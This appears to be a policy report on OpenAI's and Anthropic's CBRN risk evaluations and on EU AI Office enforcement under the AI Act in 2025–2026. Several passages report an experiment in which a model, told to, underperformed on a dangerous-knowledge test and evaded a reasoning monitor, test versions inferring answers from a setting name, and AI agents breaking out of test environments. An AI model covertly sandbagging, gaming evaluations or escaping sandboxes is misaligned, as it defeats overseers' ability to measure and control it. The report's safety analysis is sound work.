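The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' policies with the Code's measures in three tables published in November 2025. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers how companies choose which risks to assess, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers safeguards, and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers release decisions and responsibilities. OpenAI's policy was from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, so both were older than the final Code. xAI published its policy in August and Google in September, but both companies had published earlier versions.

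The September version of Google's policy added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. The Code may have influenced that addition. The policy already covered CBRN risk.

In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic wrote that the mandatory Frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It singled out CBRN weapons among the catastrophic risks that companies would have to assess.

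Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it now uses for legal compliance, in December 2025. It said at the time that it did so because SB 53, a Californian law, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish such a framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the compliance framework also serves "other regulatory requirements" and contains a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. These tiers are therefore public mainly because of the Californian law, though they may also satisfy the Code.

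The Code has probably most affected what companies send to the AI Office, such as estimates of when their models will reach the next risk tier and comparisons of risk with and without safeguards. It could also have kept companies from dropping some existing practices. Companies' public documents are poor evidence for either effect.

### OpenAI from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

In June 2025, before OpenAI signed the Code, its executives told the news site Axios that upcoming models would soon reach the High risk tier for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. High is below Critical, although Fortune called it OpenAI's highest risk tier.

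On 17 July 2025, a week after the Commission published the Code, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools on its own. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran targeted red-teaming for biology and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

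GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, but it stayed at High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning in some detail.

OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down. Four tests measure this skill indirectly by having the model answer questions or work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI based the pass marks on human experts' scores.

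| Test for the High tier | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

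Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper limit. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment and would have passed two without it.

The percentages for the tacit knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting the refusals as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. Leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the pass mark. OpenAI's conclusion holds under both adjustments, though the raw score alone would have suggested the opposite. Testing a version of the model without trained refusals, as OpenAI did for its Critical tests, would have given a more direct answer.

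OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed because they may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between strong models. This does not undermine the High classification, but retiring them would leave OpenAI with fewer ways to measure further progress. All four tests are written, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that good written answers do not necessarily help a novice do laboratory work. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

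### OpenAI's tests for the Critical tier

A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or if it can do all the necessary work without human intervention. OpenAI concentrates on biological design, which it considers one of the main obstacles. It asks the model to predict unseen results of harmless or low-risk experiments, most of them unpublished.

| Test for the Critical tier | Threshold | Best Astra score | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model |
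|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus package DNA | 0.60 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses of bacteria mutate over a month (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra did not reach any of the thresholds. It was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the three tests where the models were compared, despite being far better at cybersecurity. This supports OpenAI's decision to assess biology separately from general capability.

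The thresholds are less well founded than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says three were difficult to set. It chose those three after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds make the tier measurable, as the Code requires, but another company could reasonably have set them differently.

OpenAI retired two other design tests with this release. In one, some unfinished versions of the model inferred the expected number of correct answers from the name of a software setting. In the other, a computer model scored the answers, so a good score might have meant only that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes. These are failures of what the Code calls internal and external validity, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them.

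SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release and found more progress than OpenAI's own design tests did. SecureBio asked a version of Astra without biological refusals to rebuild six biological AI models from published papers. It reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce workable protein designs within the test's limits on time and computing power. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on written questions about human pathogens.

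These results are relevant to the worry that a chatbot will operate specialised biological tools for someone who could not use them alone. They do not show that Astra has reached Critical, since designing a workable protein falls far short of designing a weapon. But a company that looked only at OpenAI's four prediction tests would have missed the improvement.

### Can the tests be trusted?

OpenAI studied whether Astra could deliberately underperform on a safety test without being noticed. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used a separate monitor to check the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating.

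When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

OpenAI had instructed the models to cheat, so the experiment does not show that Astra cheated in its real CBRN tests. OpenAI also found Astra less inclined than its predecessor to break safety rules. But one of the main ways of checking for deception during tests now works much less well. Astra's results were all below the Critical threshold, but the weaker check is a reason for a wider safety margin.

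Anthropic also looked for deliberate underperformance or refusals in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It had a model examine 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz is a blogger who reviews system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. He agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

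### Anthropic's path to CB-1 and CB-2

The *System card* for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several knowledge tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the level of help it was worried about, so it treated its first tier as reached. It released the model, before the final Code existed, with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures.

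In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and changed its labels. The new policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside reader's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model was the first under the new policy, and Anthropic thought it had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold.

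This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires tiers for CBRN whatever else a company considers. Anthropic may avoid the conflict by keeping its tiers in the Frontier Compliance Framework. It can also argue that a single score would be a poor guide, because a strong model gets top marks on many fixed tests long before it can replace an expert.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but described the decision as much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it placed Claude Opus 5 at the same level. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. If the change also affected its Framework under the Code, Anthropic had to explain it to the AI Office.

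Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic again put the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The argument about CB-2 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model relies heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human experts.

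The comparison is a sensible shortcut if the earlier judgement was right. But Anthropic had been uncertain about that judgement, and the comparison repeats any error in it.

One of Anthropic's tests gives a better idea of what it is looking for. Teams of experts work on a demanding scientific problem with the model's help, and graders then judge how good and how feasible their reports are. Anthropic repeated this exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and compared the results with those for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main findings:

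- Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 8.4 working days without Opus 5.5, and 15 working days without Mythos 5.2.
- No report from any model so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. In one about rare earths, 14 of 16 thought so.
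- Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how original small variations on existing work were, and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

If the Opus 5.5 teams also had a limit of sixteen hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that they worked about four times as fast as they would have without the model. The figure for Mythos 5.2 is seven and a half times. Those are large savings, even allowing for the graders' guesswork about how long the work would have taken. Anthropic's case for staying below CB-2 must therefore rest on quality, meaning the low feasibility scores and the models' poor judgement about which ideas were new or important.

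That case is plausible, because an expert who gets a bad plan faster has not gained much. But Anthropic does not say what feasibility score would move a model into CB-2, which makes the tier less clearly measurable than OpenAI's Critical tier, at least from public information. Mowshowitz objected to this omission. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that reached it. A stated limit, such as an average feasibility score of 5 out of 10, would have its own problems, but it would let the AI Office check whether Anthropic had moved it.

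### Changing the safeguards in 2026

Anthropic's filters for biology have changed faster than its tiers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, in June 2026, the filters sent a wide range of biological questions to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mowshowitz called the range sometimes comically broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and estimated that the safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI development together affected about 5% of ordinary requests.

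Anthropic then cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. The change is close to what recital (f) of the Code encourages. Whether it was also safe depends on how many dangerous requests the old filter caught that the new one misses, which the drop in blocks does not measure.

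Opus 5 had lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, although it looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed the stricter filters if Opus did not. Anthropic attributed the difference to Opus 5's other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and overcomplicating tasks. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1.

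Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if these safeguards hinder their work, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This is a form of staged access, which is consistent with what Anthropic concluded from its five misuse cases.

OpenAI has put more work into making the model itself resist manipulation. It tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, including some about biology. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise the attacks. Astra refused much more often than its predecessors. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that protect the public version, so they measure only the model's own resistance, not how well all the safeguards work together.

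### Chemical, radiological and nuclear testing

OpenAI and Anthropic test biology much more thoroughly than the other three fields. Every test in the two OpenAI tables above is biological. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is more severe, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemistry. This substitution may be adequate for some laboratory skills, but a model could improve at chemistry without improving at virology.

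Radiological and nuclear weapons are not part of either company's main tiers. Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 describes its weapons tests as chemical and biological. The earlier card for Claude Opus 4.1, which came out days after the Act's duties began, has a section headed "CBRN evaluations" but lists only biological results under it.

In May 2025 Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested its models instead. Anthropic did not publish the results. In August 2025 the two announced a filter that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

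The secrecy is understandable, but US law may stop Anthropic from sharing the agency's results with the AI Office, which leaves a gap under the Code. The companies could justify a light assessment of radiological risk with METR's argument that the death toll would be relatively low. It is unclear from their public cards whether the AI Office receives a light assessment or none.

### External evaluators and test periods

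SecureBio's work on Astra is a good public example of what the Code calls for. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version and one without biological refusals, and turned off the filters for the capability tests. SecureBio also tested two versions with safeguards. However, outsiders see its findings mostly through OpenAI's summary, which doesn't give the number of days or staff involved.

SecureBio also belongs to the consortium that the AI Office hired to work on CBRN risk. This does not disqualify it under the Code, which requires independence only from the signatory. The Office may benefit from advisers who have tested the models. But it could be awkward for SecureBio to advise the Office on whether tests like its own are good enough.

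It is less clear whether external evaluators tested Opus 5.5 for weapons risk. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators but does not specify whether either did so. In the system card's summary, Anthropic cites outside findings to support its conclusion about AI research, but cites none in the paragraph on chemical and biological risk.

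Anthropic might not have needed an outside CBRN test if Opus 5.5 qualified as "similarly safe or safer" relative to Mythos 5.1. A modest difference between the two models is not enough by itself to show this, and Anthropic would have to justify the claim in its Model Report.

Limited testing time is another weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether people could still follow and monitor Astra's reasoning. It reported that limited time had made its analysis less thorough and that it could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. This work is relevant to whether a model could hide its abilities in a CBRN test, though it did not concern CBRN directly.

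Companies' own staff face similar pressure. Anthropic included a separate heading on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure in the Opus 4.6 card's section on the release decision. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 later came out only 15 business days apart, fewer than the 20 in the Code's example of a test period, although testing of the second model could have begun before the first was released.

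### Outside ratings and unseen evidence

Independent ratings of the companies mostly cover general safety, and none assesses whether a signatory has kept its CBRN commitments. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The grades cover many subjects besides weapons and reward openness, so a company that tested carefully but published little would do badly.

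Model cards differ a good deal in how much they disclose. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz described OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 as "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for two recent models. OpenAI's later card for Astra gives much more detail on biology, with scores, thresholds and the reasons for abandoning old tests. Longer cards are not always more informative, since Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages but do not state a limit for CB-2.

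The Model Reports should contain evidence that would resolve many of these doubts. OpenAI's should include some of the answers behind the percentages in its card, and Anthropic's should show whether anyone outside the company tested Opus 5.5 for weapons risk. xAI's and Mistral's Frameworks should show whether they have any capability tiers for CBRN. The AI Office can check all of this, while outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

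## Enforcement: the AI Office's tests, powers and first requests, 2025 to December 2026

To check a company's claims about CBRN risk, the AI Office needs its own tests, people who can run them, and the legal power to examine a model. It began buying tests in 2025, and its legal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 it had publicly used only the mildest of those powers, requesting information, and its requests apparently did not single out CBRN.

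### The tender and the CBRN consortium

In spring 2025, while the Code was in its third draft, the Commission offered EUR 9 million for technical help in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, splits the work into six lots, which different bidders can win. Four lots match the Code's four specified risks, including CBRN. The fifth covers sociotechnical risks, and the sixth pays for software and cloud computing to test models that work as agents.

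If the lots were equal, each would get EUR 1.5 million, or EUR 500,000 a year over the three years of the CBRN contract. The amount of work varies by lot, so the CBRN lot may get more. The sum is still modest for four kinds of weapon, and a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' could use up much of it.

A consortium led by FAR.AI announced in February 2026 that it had won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists these members:

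| Organisation | Role | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and red-teaming |
| SecureBio | Partner | Assessment of biological threats |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | Knowledge of all four CBRN fields |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building evaluations |

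A specialist organisation is dedicated to biology, while only one subcontractor has listed expertise in chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The companies' own tests also focus more on biology than on the other three areas.

The consortium first holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It then builds tests to match, adds suitable public ones, and writes a standard procedure and reporting template. It runs larger studies on request, such as red-teaming or human uplift trials, and regularly briefs the Office on new models, safeguards and incidents.

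The thresholds could be the most useful part. Signatories set their own CBRN tiers, and without its own thresholds, the Office can do little more than compare one company's tiers with another's. The template would also help address GovAI's complaint that companies' reporting on biological risk is hard to compare.

The new tests will be private to the Commission, which keeps the questions away from attackers and out of companies' training data. But scientists outside the project can't check whether the tests measure what they should, and a company that fails one will want to see it.

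SecureBio will adapt established tests, such as its own Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that these miss. The new tests probably matter more, because strong models do so well on some older ones that OpenAI is considering retiring them. SecureBio will also give human experts the same questions, so that models' scores can be compared with theirs. It won a similar contract earlier from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the EU and the US may end up relying on some of the same tests.

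Neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio gave a date for the first finished test. The enforcement powers began only six months after they announced the award, so much of the work was probably still to be done then. Because the tests are private, outsiders may never see exactly what the consortium delivers.

### Conflicts of interest

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and also works for the regulator that supervises OpenAI. Few organisations can test a model for biological risk, so overlaps like this are hard to avoid.

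*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets rules for outside experts who evaluate a model on the European Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider whether the two have had a contract, looking back at least 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect what they learn. A provider can object to an expert, with reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt.

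These rules go further than the Code, which covers only an evaluator's independence from the company whose model it tests. The Commission must consider ties to any provider, so recent paid work for OpenAI would count even if the expert was about to test an Anthropic model. But such a tie does not automatically rule an expert out.

Writing test questions is also different from evaluating a particular model, so much of the consortium's work may fall outside these rules. As a simple precaution, SecureBio could build the biology tests and someone else could run them on OpenAI's models.

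### Advisers and staff

The Scientific Panel has 60 expert members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In October 2026, Virkkunen cited the panel's recommendations when she defended the Act's ability to keep up with new models. She also said the Commission guides companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. The Commission can skip the usual public call for experts and appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

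The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The adviser appears to be a Professor Abate, whose career the Commission describes in its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. His doctorate is in electrical engineering and computer sciences, so the Office will need other people for the biology and chemistry.

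Reports of the Office's size in July 2026 differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, while Soares counted 38 in the safety team. The Associated Press, cited in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, reported that the EU had added 38 people to the Office, who may be the same team Soares counted. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter had asked for 100.

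### The legal powers

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, but they can't themselves bring a CBRN case against a model's provider. The table follows the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Step | Main condition |
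|---|---|---|
| 90 | The Scientific Panel sends the Office a "qualified alert" | The Panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level, or thinks a model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | It needs any extra information to assess compliance |
| 92 | The Office evaluates the model | The information it has is insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk |
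| 93 | The Commission requires measures, from safeguards to a recall | The measures are necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | The Commission imposes a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Panel must give facts and reasons in an alert. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its other powers, but it doesn't have to. The Panel could also use an alert to propose a general-purpose biological AI model for the highest tier.

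Companies that build products on a model can also report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 to the Office, through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission has opened a confidential tool for whistleblowers, which a provider's biologists could use if managers ignored a worrying test result.

### Requests and evaluations

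The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending a formal request. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may also request information for the Scientific Panel if the Panel gives good reasons.

The European Commission's *Article 92* describes two routes to testing a model. To check whether a provider complies with the Act, the AI Office must first have found the available information insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, it needs only to consult the AI Board before testing. In an urgent biological case, the second route would save weeks of correspondence.

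The implementing regulation lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its parameters, its source code and the machines it runs on. This access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees, and it must be free of technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. For a CBRN test, this should allow the AI Office to demand a version of the model without trained refusals or filters.

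The Commission can also require a provider to turn off logging of the evaluation. This would help keep the questions in the private CBRN tests secret from the provider.

### Ordering safeguards or a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

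Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly not with Article 55, which covers CBRN risk. The Office therefore can't use this power to order a company to repeat a weak biology assessment. It would have to test the model itself and find something worrying before it could order better safeguards.

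The harsher power to withdraw a model doesn't expressly require an earlier evaluation, but a withdrawal would be hard to justify without one because it must still be necessary and appropriate.

The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such emergency procedure, so a company might argue in court that implementing rules can't create one.

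A provider can avoid a formal order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and declare the matter closed. For instance, a provider could commit to letting only vetted laboratories use a model's advanced virology abilities. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments.

### Hearings and time limits

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, such as the right to be heard. The Commission must also send a provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.

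The company receives the documents cited in the findings with any secrets removed. In most cases, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file. An outside biologist could therefore examine a secret CBRN test on the company's behalf without passing the questions to its engineers. But the right of access excludes the Commission's confidential and internal documents, so the Commission might refuse to show the test.

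The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A company that released a poorly tested model in 2026 could still face a fine well into the 2030s.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI left the main powers over models as they were. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 93.

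The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when the same company makes both the system and the model inside it. In these cases, the Office can inspect business premises, order a company to keep documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income. It can also recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. Articles 88 to 94 contain no equivalent powers for models.

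The duty to assess CBRN risk applies to models, so the Office can't simply use a chatbot inspection to investigate a biology evaluation. But the Act lets it use information from such inspections for any purpose under the Act, so if inspectors found evidence of a bad CBRN assessment while investigating something else, the Office could probably use it.

### Fines

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

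| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 600 million | 3% |
| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million | 7.5% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the fixed amount is as a share of its turnover. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, applies the lower of its limits to small companies, but that rule is only for fines under Article 99.

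When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made under the Code. Article 101 doesn't specify how much those commitments count, or whether they raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a company gets some credit for commitments it has tried to keep, and that a signatory that ignored its own Framework gets much less.

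### What the Commission must prove

The Code isn't law, so the Commission can't fine a company just for breaking it. To fine a company in a CBRN case, the Commission has to show that the company provides a systemic-risk model, that Article 55 already applied to that model, and that the company intentionally or negligently failed to comply with the article. For models released before August 2025, Article 55 doesn't apply until August 2027.

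Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and an assessment of systemic risks, so a careless biology test can be a breach in itself. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone came to harm, or that the model could really help someone make a weapon.

Showing that a test was careless is difficult when experts disagree about what a good test looks like. The Code helps the Commission most with this problem, because it describes in some detail what adequate testing involves, though a company can still argue that another method is just as good.

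False answers are easier to punish. If a company told the Office that independent biologists had tested its model when nobody had, the Commission would only have to establish that the testing never took place, without settling a dispute about virology. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking Article 55.

### A hypothetical case

Two fictional companies, Rowan and Hazel, each release a new systemic-risk chatbot in September 2026. Only Rowan has signed the safety chapter. Each company has an annual turnover of EUR 20 billion.

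Both made the mistake of testing biology only with multiple-choice questions, using the public version of the model, and marking every refusal as a wrong answer. The low scores convinced them that their models knew little about dangerous viruses. Neither used an outside evaluator.

| Stage | Rowan (signatory) | Hazel (non-signatory) |
|---|---|---|
| How the problem comes to light | The Office notices refusals marked as wrong answers in the samples in Rowan's Model Report | The Scientific Panel sends an alert after a member finds the model unusually good at explaining failed experiments |
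| Request for information | The full test records, and why Rowan had no outside evaluator | The whole risk assessment, how Hazel identified its risks, and why its method satisfies Article 55 |
| Evaluation by the Office | A version without refusals scores above human experts | The same |
| Measures | Filters and vetted access for advanced biology, offered by the company or ordered by the Commission | The same |
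| Preliminary findings | Article 55 breach, with Rowan's departures from the Code as evidence | Article 55 breach, with the Code as one example of adequate testing |
| Maximum fine | EUR 600 million; the Commission must consider Rowan's commitments under the Code | EUR 600 million; Hazel has no Code commitments to consider |

The Office would probably find Rowan's mistake sooner, because Rowan has to send its evidence without being asked. Hazel's mistake might go unnoticed until someone raised an alarm. Hazel would then have more to explain, starting with whether it had considered CBRN risk at all.

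Signing the Code may earn Rowan a smaller fine, but Rowan also promised in writing to draw out the model's full abilities and to look for independent evaluators. That makes it harder for Rowan to claim that it did not know its tests were inadequate. Hazel can say that it made no such promise and chose a different method in good faith. This defence would be weak here, because treating a model's refusal to answer as evidence that it doesn't know the answer is a basic error by any standard.

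If either company quickly offered adequate safeguards, the Commission could make them binding and take no further action. It might well prefer that to a long case about the quality of a biology test. It could still pursue a fine for the original breach, unless its decision to accept the commitments had also ruled out a fine.

The rules set no deadline for the Office to finish any of these steps. Customers can keep using both models while the case continues, unless the Commission orders interim measures.

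### The first requests, August 2026

Sources disagree about when the Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more convincing because Mätzler is closer to the companies that received the letters and 29 August was a Saturday. The Office may have sent some letters later that week.

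They also disagree about whether companies had to answer. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Since the Omnibus, a company that receives a "simple request" about an AI system may decline to answer but may not give false information. Article 91, which covers models, has no voluntary version. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* also notes that a refusal is enough for a fine. So the requests were binding despite their title, although a company that misunderstood it might hope for some leniency.

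Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab 48 instead links the 30 or more companies to safety and security. Mondaq's account fits better with Virkkunen's statement that roughly ten companies received the safety questions. It is also compatible with Mätzler's report that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

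Neither Mondaq's summary nor Virkkunen's description of the safety questions mentions CBRN. The questions are still relevant to it, because a signatory's full answer about external evaluation should include biological and chemical testing. But a company could write at length about cybersecurity and say little about biology, and the Office would then have to ask again.

A request for information doesn't mean the Office suspects a breach. Sending the same broad questions to all the leading developers is a sensible way to begin, because the answers show where their practices differ. For CBRN, a narrower request would be more useful, such as one for every test of novice uplift since August 2025.

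### September to December 2026

In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get a grip on their most advanced models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that he made the remark after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. It also reports that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

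On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first requests and that the Office was analysing the replies.

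Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission may find CBRN misuse even harder to learn about, because a victim may go public when an agent breaks into its computers, but a scientist who uses a chatbot for dangerous research may leave no trace outside the provider's own records, as in the five cases that Anthropic chose to publish.

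No proceeding or fine against a model provider had become public by early December. On 2 December the Commission sent further requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

### Does the Office have enough people?

If the safety team has 38 people and supervises about ten companies, it has fewer than four people per company. They have to cover cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation as well as CBRN. The incidents of 2026 also drew much of their attention to cybersecurity, which Virkkunen in October called the main current risk.

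The European Commission says most of the work doesn't need formal powers. On its help page for the Act, it calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and writes that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It had already used these talks for a year to improve how companies assess and reduce risks, and it keeps the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

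This is a reasonable way to use a small team, and companies may be more open in a conversation than in a letter their lawyers have checked. But the talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have improved any biology tests. The talks also work best when the Office knows enough to recognise a weak answer. Contractors and the Scientific Panel can supply much of that knowledge, but officials still have to decide how to use it.

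### Slow access to models

In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their newest models voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but the talks had not reached the stage of discussing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

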